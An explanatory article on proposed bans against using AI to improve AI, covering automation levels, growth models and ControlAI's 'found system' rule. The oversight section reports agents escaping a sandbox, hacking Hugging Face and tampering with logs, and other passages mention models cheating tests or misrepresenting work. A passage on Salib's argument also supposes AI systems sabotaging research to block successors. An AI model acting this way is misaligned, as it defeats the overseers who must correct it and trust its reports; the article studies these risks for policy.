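# Proposed bans on using AI systems to improve other AI systems

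## How AI systems are used to build other AI systems

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work that goes into making new AI systems, such as writing training code, running experiments or choosing research directions. Since 2024, advocacy groups, scientists and lawmakers have proposed bans on this practice that would leave other AI development lawful. Some would outlaw it altogether, while others would require a licence or a waiting period. The proposals are mainly a response to the prospect of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones.

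In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Today the phrase usually means that AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Researchers now use AI to speed up their research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers as seeing the early stages of the feedback loop Good predicted, and others as seeing ordinary tools used in work that people still direct. Anyone drafting a ban has to take a position on this disagreement.

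### How developers make a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts, step by step, until the model predicts text well. People choose the data and write the programs that adjust the numbers, but they don't write the numbers themselves. Building a model has roughly five stages: data, experiments, the main training run, later refinement, and testing. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now use AI systems at every stage.

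Developers start building an AI system by collecting and filtering enormous quantities of text and code. Much of it comes from the internet, and the supply is finite. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper by 22 authors from universities, AI companies and policy institutes, warns that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this limit by having models produce training data. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and the model learns from the results.

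Researchers then run experiments. A full-scale training run costs too much for trying things out, so they test new ideas on smaller models and estimate whether the results will hold up at scale. *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024), a commentary from the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why this stage suits automation. AI progress depends more on experiments than on theory, and each experiment needs a good deal of code, much of which is easy to specify and its success easy to measure. AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) now write and run such experiments. AI systems also help judge research ideas, and Chan and colleagues cite cases in which they predicted better than human experts which ideas would succeed. In one early demonstration, an automated pipeline came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote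 a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, which has lower standards than the main conference.

The main training run follows, and it can take three months or more. Its size is measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. AI mainly helps at this stage by improving the code that runs the chips. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a recurring internal test in which each new model must make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's real training runs may have sped up much less than the test code, since its engineers had presumably been tuning them for years.

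A model fresh from that run is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers train it further on examples and feedback. They call this post-training, or fine-tuning when the extra data is narrow. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used a task from this stage in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older one, Opus 4.6, got in eight. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it gives no estimate of how people would have done without AI.

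People have also tried to run this stage without human involvement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that tested training techniques on a mid-sized language model for four rounds and used each round's results to change its next experiments. The model's benchmark scores rose modestly.

The last stage is testing what the model can do, whether it behaves as intended, and where it fails. OpenAI says it uses code-executing agents to help train, evaluate and secure its future models. AI systems still struggle to find out why something went wrong. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete when given hours or days, and Chan and colleagues write that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

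Nearly all of this work is software engineering of some kind. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes this point in arguing that automation would come quickly. The overlap with ordinary software work also makes a ban awkward to draft, because an assistant that can fix a bug in a payroll program can also fix one in a training script.

### Degrees of involvement

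AI can do a little or almost all of the work in these five stages. At the low end, the programmer makes every decision and uses AI to save typing, for example by letting a tool such as GitHub Copilot finish a line of code or by copying in a fix that a chatbot suggests.

By late 2024 Amazon had an AI agent that could read the relevant files for a new feature, design a solution and make the edits, although RAND judged that autumn that agents still needed substantial guidance. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post, Claude began running code in 2025, where before it had only suggested code for engineers to paste, and in 2026 Anthropic's models began working alone for longer stretches.

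Further up the scale, a person picks a task and gives a high-level instruction, and the AI system does most of the work from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic uses the word "leads" for Claude's role in such work. At the top, the system also decides which questions are worth pursuing, and eventually plans and builds its successor. "Fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement (RSI) is this process running without human direction.

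Researchers have proposed several ways to classify how far AI research has been automated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper published in October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues introduced a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. They judge that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Much of this work happens inside companies, so there may be undisclosed systems that do. A preprint by researchers in China, which Live Science reported on in September, has five levels, from development led mostly by people to systems that improve their own way of improving. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, and that there may never be an obvious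 "last" model built by humans.

A cruder division into two may be more useful for the argument about bans. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it can plan and carry out the development of its successor alone. Weak recursion is common; smiths, for example, used iron tools to make more iron. The essay argues that strong recursion has never happened. AI companies use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for both. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, says some companies count any AI contribution to improving a model, while others reserve the term for AI doing so fully autonomously. RSI has been under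 way for years by the first definition, but nobody has shown it by the second.

### How far automation has gone

The most quoted figures come from Anthropic. Claude's share of the code merged into the company's systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls that number "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity. The 80% figure is also easy to misread, because engineers direct and review that code, and a company could reach 100% with people still making every important decision.

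Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that AI "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. (Chan and colleagues date the 1% figure to March; other accounts say February.) The Associated Press stressed that the models were working under human supervision. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated "researcher" by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that AI development at his company xAI was not yet fully automated, but might be by the end of 2026 and would be no later than 2027.

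All of these are companies' statements about themselves. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's June numbers were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public, when evidence of rapid growth could help it. There is also no common standard for judging such statements. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

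For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from METR, an outside group, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of a composite index of benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up and described that guess as substantially uncertain.

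METR's findings fall below the top of the scale of AI involvement. Researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff reported "signs of life". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cited informal polls and interviews in which employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive, on average. If models are improving only twice as fast, then either people overrate the help they get or most of it goes into work that does not limit how fast models improve.

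Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the decision, writing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but the public is left to rely mainly on METR's judgement.

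Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on 10 November the company told American securities regulators it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed such an effect from current models. A day earlier it had written that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. METR had already disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier set of models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's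 early-warning threshold.

Other evidence suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. Forecasters often track the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish. Naam finds that the tasks models finish in real work at these companies are far shorter than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's internal figure for task length at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. The analysis uses little if any Anthropic data, because Anthropic has not released comparable detail, so it does not directly contradict METR's review. Both could be right, because models can improve quickly on well-defined tasks with a clear score while lagging well behind on messier ones,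 such as deciding what to work on.

### How this ban differs from other restrictions

A cap on training compute limits how many operations a developer may spend on a model, whether people or AI systems do the research. Under a cap, AI agents could keep searching for algorithms that get more out of each operation. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Under a ban on AI research automation, a company could still train as large a model as it could afford, provided that people did the research.

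A ban on superintelligence would prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in nearly all domains, however it is built. The ban considered here would prohibit using AI systems to improve other AI systems, which might lead to superintelligence or might only produce better chatbots a little sooner. Human researchers working without AI would violate only the first ban, and only if they succeeded in building superintelligence.

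Rules on public release, such as a duty to test a model before selling it, do not cover a developer's in-house use of its own unreleased models. AI research automation mostly happens during this internal deployment. The acceleration that METR described at Anthropic came from unreleased internal models, the latest of which finished training in September or October 2026.

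## Why this use of AI is singled out

Anyone who would forbid AI research automation and leave other AI development lawful needs a reason for treating this one use differently. Supporters of a ban put the reason in various ways, but it rests on four premises:

1. Automated AI research feeds back on itself, so progress could speed up enormously.
2. People lose oversight of the research as they leave it, and a misaligned AI system (one with goals its developers did not intend) could corrupt its successors.
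3. Society would have less time to respond to the dangers.
4. Restricting this one activity costs less than stopping AI development.

The premises are fairly independent. Someone who doubts that progress will ever explode might still want people to keep control of AI research, and someone who expects an explosion might think the drawbacks of a ban outweigh its benefits. Most of the evidence for the first three premises comes from Chan and colleagues, who mainly want governments to gather information and prepare limits and do not propose a flat ban. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes a little further. He thinks the dangers could justify legislation, and his list of options includes bans on certain approaches.

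### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues treat each better generation of AI systems as a larger and faster research staff. They focus on software (algorithms, data and code) because a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

The number of AI systems doing research could become very large. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers frontier developers employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate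 also assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems, which may be optimistic.

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. In fields from farming to computer chips, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more research labour. A parameter called r, the returns to research effort, measures whether growth in the AI workforce would outrun this effect. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

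The model behind this is short. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, λ is the effect of extra labour on the speed of research, and β is the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises as A rises whenever λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r. Some improvements make AI researchers smarter and not cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume the same proportionality for these, and call that assumption potentially questionable.

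Two other researchers, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying values, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and the first nine take about 17 months in total.

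The 17 months begin only once AI systems do all of the research. The estimates of r are also very uncertain: the 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so r could be below 1 in two of them. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains they credit to software may have come from chips, which would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made to models after the main training run, which would make the estimates too low.

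The value of λ is also odd. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output, whereas economists usually expect output to less than double because people duplicate each other's work. Ord uses the same equation with λ no higher than 1. Keeping r at 1.39 and setting λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still very fast. The result depends much more on r staying above 1 throughout than on λ.

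### Four frictions

Diminishing returns are the only friction that r measures. Chan and colleagues list three more: limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

The evidence on compute is mixed. Researchers need chips to test ideas, and limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this bottleneck, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and they may get better at it. Data matters less in fields where a program can check the answers. An AI agent can change training code and quickly see whether training got faster, but in biology it would have to wait for laboratory results.

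Nobody has measured which research tasks will be hard to automate. Davidson and three co-authors offer at best indirect evidence. They found in a mathematical model that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, overcome the bottleneck created by tasks that people still do.

The fourth friction may be more serious than it looks in the 17-month calculation. By the ninth doubling, software quality would double in about two weeks. A large training run takes three months or more, so most of the late gains would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how far either can go.

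Ord studied this friction mathematically. In equations like the one above, software quality reaches infinity at a finite date if r is greater than 1. Hardly anyone takes this literally, but it encourages the impression that an explosion would have no natural limit. Ord shows that such growth requires the time for each cycle (building a better system, then using it to build the next) to shrink towards zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle further.

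*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a related limit, using a reproduction number like the one used to study epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads, over one development cycle, to further improvements that add up to more than the original. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow to at most 2.25 times its size in a year, however many chips or researchers the developer adds. Neither result rules out a tenfold pace.

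### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether, even before full automation, the feedback loop of AI improving AI is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or chips. Its rough answer is that the loop isn't strong enough now, though it seems to be getting stronger.

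One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, and the analysis estimates that this adds about seven points to the index. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year as companies hired people and bought chips. For AI alone to sustain the pace, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which means raising research productivity by about 15% per point.

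To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear boost at the start of that period and a fourfold boost at the end, which is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, and they think it is very likely too high. The true effect on research should be smaller still, because experiments take just as long to run when engineers work faster.

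However, an average over 16 points hides the trend, because the early points probably did little for research and the recent ones more. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A gain of 15% per point over all 16 points would have required a speed-up of roughly ten times. Anthropic employees have since estimated a twelvefold gain, but progress in the company's models has not sped up nearly as much.

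In a July note from METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold, citing this same work. The two papers differ more on what would follow from full automation. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research, which plays the same role as r, at about 1. At exactly 1, the pace would never rise tenfold. They chose a value of about 1 partly because they had no data on how companies divide their research spending.

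Under the calibration, the feedback premise still stands as a forecast, but supporters of a ban can't argue that the explosion has already begun. They can still argue that the best time to act is before the threshold. Burtsev's model gives this argument some support, since an AI research system can start amplifying its own improvements before anyone sees progress speed up. But rapid progress doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop, because a developer can also speed up progress with more money, chips and staff.

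Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of research until the other parts limit further progress. Suppose training a model takes two kinds of computation and AI lowers the cost of only one. Once that cost is close to zero, lowering it further barely changes the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples, since many researchers think agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

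Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself was "nonsense". He pointed out that self-improving programs have existed for decades, and argued that a system can't keep improving itself without also improving its training and hardware and testing itself exhaustively in the real world. AI systems already help improve training. His hardware requirement seems too strong, because the case for self-improvement through software assumes a roughly constant stock of chips, but the requirement becomes a good objection if experiments need more and more compute.

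Bentley's best point may be the one about testing. A program can score many AI research experiments, but Live Science also notes that models can raise their scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. A loop that optimised benchmark scores in this way could look like an intelligence explosion while the models' actual abilities improved far less.

### Oversight and corrupted successors

People who do research notice things that they would miss in a report about it. Chan and colleagues warn that if people stop doing the research, they could lose the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. Nobody knows how to reliably use AI systems to check other AI systems instead, and recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Anthropic, which is trying to automate its own research, has also said that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people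 losing control of AI.

AI research differs from other work that companies hand over to AI because it shapes later AI systems. A misaligned system that answers customers' emails can do harm in those emails, but one that prepares training data, writes training code or tests new models could pass its faults on to later systems, by accident or deliberately. Ord worries that a single unaligned system could corrupt every later one.

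Chan and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 internal agents a cybersecurity test that each was supposed to work on in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

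This is good evidence that agents inside a leading company can cooperate without permission, get out of a closed environment and interfere with the records that people would use to catch them. It isn't evidence about corrupted successors, because the agents were taking a hacking test, not doing AI research. Chan and colleagues cite the case only to show that AI systems can get past containment. Hacking may also be especially likely during a hacking test. A ban on AI research automation would probably not have prevented the incident, since the agents were being tested and were not the researchers running the test.

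The connection to AI research is therefore an analogy, though a fairly close one. Research agents also run in large numbers, execute code and work for long stretches with little supervision. Many would not need to break in anywhere, because their work already gives them access to training code and data. That could make it easier to corrupt a successor than it was to hack Hugging Face, but Chan and colleagues give no example of a system that has corrupted its successor.

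An argument from the opposite direction comes from Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Standard accounts of AI risk assume that any capable system with goals would try to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replies that an improved version might have different goals and more power, and would threaten the original for the same reasons that superhuman AI would threaten people. (He talks of AI systems wanting and fearing things, but needs only the claim that they would act as if they did.)

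Giving the successor the same official goal would not solve the problem, since AI systems don't reliably learn the goal that their training rewards. Salib's example is an AI that researchers trained to open locked chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. During training there were always fewer keys than chests. When the researchers later put it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, because it had learned to pursue the keys themselves. A system like this couldn't easily copy its real goals into a successor, because those goals are spread across billions of numbers that it understands no better than people do.

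Salib then thinks an AI system would probably acquire three abilities in order of difficulty, first seeing this danger, then improving itself, and finally making sure that an improved version shared its goals. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous, but only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. A system of roughly human ability would therefore hold back from improving itself until it had solved alignment, and progress would level off for a time, at least if the AI systems had any say.

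If Salib is right, the case for expecting a feedback loop is weaker, because the AI systems expected to drive it would decline to improve other systems. Deliberate corruption also becomes less of a concern, since a misaligned system would find it hard to give the next one its own goals. But cruder corruption, such as spoiling the next model's safety training, might need much less skill.

Using this argument against a ban raises two difficulties. First, Salib sets aside, in a footnote, tool-like AI systems that people use to improve AI, and calls them a serious danger. Companies are now doing something close to this, with people choosing the goals and AI doing much of the work. Second, Salib suggests as a possible safeguard that unwilling systems might stop people from building better ones by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code and producing illusory results. A company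 that gets over 80% of its merged code from AI would regard such sabotage as a disaster for oversight. Salib's argument may therefore weaken the feedback premise only by strengthening the oversight premise.

### Time to respond

If progress did accelerate, dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and sudden job losses would arrive sooner. Defences might speed up too, but less evenly. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In biology, Chan and colleagues point out, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In the labour market, Cunningham and colleagues think the costs of adjustment may rise with the speed of change.

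Ord adds that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Acceleration would also widen the gap between competitors. If progress were ten times faster, a company three months behind the leader would trail by two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Chan and colleagues worry that this could let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it.

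The main reason to doubt that society would lose so much time is that AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities needed to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that matter to the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI research might speed up greatly while hospitals, factories and governments changed slowly. Chan and colleagues accept that this could happen, and add that AI might speed up safety research as well. But AI would first master work whose results are easy to check, such as programming, which is also useful for cyberattacks. Narrow acceleration might therefore give society more time to deal with biological weapons but very little time to secure its computers.

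This premise also supports restrictions beyond a ban on automated research, because society loses time whenever progress is fast, whatever the cause. If METR's guess about Anthropic is right, an effective ban would remove most of the recent speed-up there but leave progress at its 2024 and 2025 pace, which many supporters of a ban already thought was too fast.

### Is this the cheapest place to intervene?

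Burtsev's model gives the best theoretical reason for targeting AI research automation in particular. Extra compute, money or staff speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so limiting them would slow progress but leave the feedback as strong as before. To weaken the feedback, a government would have to reduce how much AI contributes to research, how much of that contribution reaches the next model, or how quickly it gets there. A ban acts on these three factors. In principle, it would still let human researchers continue their work and companies train and sell large models.

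The separation is less clean in practice, because better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in an extended version of their model and find that it could in principle sustain acceleration even if AI did not contribute to research. They expect it to work more slowly than the research loop. A ban on AI research automation would not restrict it.

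Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, has suggested a much smaller restriction, which Willison (2026) quoted in June. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard does not want to slow RSI. He was challenging Anthropic, which he said had kept its best model for its own research while stopping others from using it that way. His rule would impose little burden, since it would bind one company at a time. It seems the frontier could still advance under this rule, though Howard claimed that by definition it would not. A rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the leader could still improve its own model with people and older systems.

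Any ban would delay benefits and carry the risk that rivals continue. A broader ban would also disrupt more research, and how much more depends on what counts as automated research. Banning only fully autonomous research would disrupt almost nothing today, because no company is known to do it. But in Burtsev's model the loop can amplify itself while people still take part, provided that AI's contributions pass efficiently into the next system, so this narrow ban could miss much of the danger. Banning AI from writing any code used in AI research would cover far more of the loop. It would also force Anthropic's engineers to go back to writing most of their code by hand, and the ban would start to lose its advantage over a general halt to AI development.

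## Defining the ban by kind of system: the advocacy plans of 2024 and 2025

Drafters can look for a middle ground between a ban that would disrupt almost nothing and one that would force engineers to go back to writing code by hand. In October 2024 ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed one based on how an AI system is made. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, distinguishes software that people write from systems produced by training, and would stop trained systems from doing major work on one another.

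### The rule and its purpose

The plan has three phases. Phase 0 contains measures that countries could adopt immediately, and its goal is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions, so that rivalry between states didn't undo those measures, and Phase 2 would build up the science needed to make powerful AI that stays under human control. The rule on AI research automation belongs to Phase 0, as one of four safety conditions:

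1. No AIs improving other AIs.
2. No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
3. No unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose developers can't show in advance what they will and won't do.
4. A limit on general intelligence, so that no AI reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

ControlAI gives two purposes for the rule against AIs improving AIs. It should prevent an "unmanageable and unforeseen intelligence explosion" by keeping the feedback loop "slow and supervisable", and it should stop a determined developer from using AI to get past the other limits. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, emphasizes the second purpose in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the new plan. He calls the rule a necessary condition, because AI systems that can improve AI systems would make any other safeguard easy to escape.

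Compute limits are the clearest example. Miotti regards training compute as the best proxy available for a model's capability, but points out that developers can get better results from the same amount. When they adopted the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a revised rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, performance rose sharply without using more compute. OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by computing for longer after training, which a cap on training compute doesn't cover. If AI systems could produce such advances quickly, a cap that seemed strict when it became law might soon be loose.

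Miotti's argument is weaker for the other conditions. A developer would have to show that a model was bounded whether people or AI systems had designed it, even if research sped up. The rule therefore does more to protect limits on what goes into a model than limits on what the finished model can do. It would still help protect limits on the finished model if tests were unreliable, or if models improved faster than a regulator could examine them.

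Miotti calls the 20-year period a forcing function for the people writing the plan. It let them check whether a given set of measures would hold off superintelligence for that long, much as one checks a proof. He also thinks governments need roughly that much time to build institutions and agree on rules, since such projects usually overrun. He expected superintelligence in three to 15 years if nobody intervened.

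Other AI development would continue during those 20 years, and Miotti expects it to transform work and education. This makes the rule harder to keep, because the AI systems that companies lawfully sold would keep getting better at programming, including the one kind that the law forbade.

### What counts as a found system

The rule would forbid any AI from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". ControlAI says it would be lawful to have an AI write a trivial function or to let GitHub Copilot correct typos, but unlawful to use a language model to train itself by optimising its own parameters, the numbers that make it up.

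ControlAI then narrows the rule with the term "found system", meaning an AI system found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. Miotti gives ChatGPT as an example and often describes such systems as grown. He singles them out because people can't predict what they will be able to do, and couldn't keep up if they improved one another at machine speed.

The rule applies when a found system plays a major part in improving another found system. People could still improve AI themselves, and hand-written programs could still optimise other hand-written programs. Miotti also excludes two uses that contribute to AI development indirectly. Nvidia could use AI to design chips, and an AI company could use AI to transcribe its meetings, even meetings about its next model.

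He says less about who would be held responsible for a violation. Companies would need procedures to prevent recursive self-improvement and would have to teach staff that it is dangerous. Courts would settle edge cases. Each country would license developers and check that they met safety conditions, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor compliance across countries.

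### Cases

Suppose an engineer asks a language model for code and puts it into the program that will train the company's next model. Both models are found systems, so the ban applies only if the contribution was "major". The podcast's host asked Miotti about almost exactly this case, involving a researcher at OpenAI. Miotti called it interesting but did not quite answer. He said ControlAI clearly wanted to prevent GPT-4 from helping considerably with the development of GPT-5, and he accepted that real cases lie on a spectrum.

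A single function written by an AI is presumably a minor contribution. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code, which is presumably major, but that share consists of thousands of contributions that might each look minor. A court that judged them one at a time would never find a violation. To judge them together, it would need to know where most of the code behind a model came from, and companies had less reason to keep such records when *A Narrow Path* was written.

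A hand-written compiler is an easier case. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a chip, and a better one can make training much faster. It remains lawful however much it helps, because no found system made the improvement. The training procedure has to be lawful for the same reason. It is a hand-written program that adjusts a model's numbers, and banning it would outlaw every trained model.

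Two developers could therefore achieve the same speed-up, one with human engineers and one with Claude, and only the second would have broken the law. ControlAI would probably accept that result, since its concern is whether people understand how the work was done. Mixed cases are more awkward, such as when engineers replace one of the compiler's hand-written rules with a small trained network that chooses the order of instructions. The network is a found system, and somebody would have to decide how much of the speed-up came from it.

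The hardest compiler to classify is one that a language model wrote. ControlAI's exemption is for code that people write, and no person wrote this code, but mathematical optimisation didn't produce it either, at least not directly. The sensible reading is that the language model is doing the improving and the compiler is its tool. But the model may have written the compiler years earlier, for a customer with no interest in AI, and it is unclear whether a frontier developer would then have to avoid it. As AI writes more of the world's software, this question would come up constantly under a rule meant to last 20 years.

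Models that label data or grade answers raise a different problem. A small model that sorts web pages into useful text and spam may count as minor, although every page passes through it. When a model grades another model's answers and researchers read the grades, it only informs people, much like the meeting transcripts that Miotti allows. But developers also use grades to change the model being graded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make a chatbot helpful, they train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well.

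Here one found system supplies the score behind every adjustment to another, which is hard to call a minor role. Read literally, the rule would forbid one of the standard methods for teaching a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, because making a model safer also improves it. ControlAI could answer that the grading model merely passes on human preferences, but that isn't true when a language model grades by its own judgement, without human ratings. Miotti thinks little of RLHF as a safety method and compares it to rewarding and hitting an animal that one doesn't understand, but he does not say whether his rule would end it.

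Developers also train a model on its own successful attempts at problems that a program can check. The rule seems to allow this if the checking program and the procedure that adjusts the model are both written by hand. But the model produces its own training data, so a strict court might consider this close to ControlAI's example of a language model training itself.

An automated search for network designs can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what proposes the designs. In such a search, a program tries many ways of arranging a network, trains a small version of each and keeps those that score best. If the program proposes designs by making random changes according to hand-written instructions, the search is lawful even if it runs for months without supervision. It is unlawful if a trained model proposes the designs and its proposals matter. The rule thus allows a good deal of automation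 as long as people wrote the software that does it.

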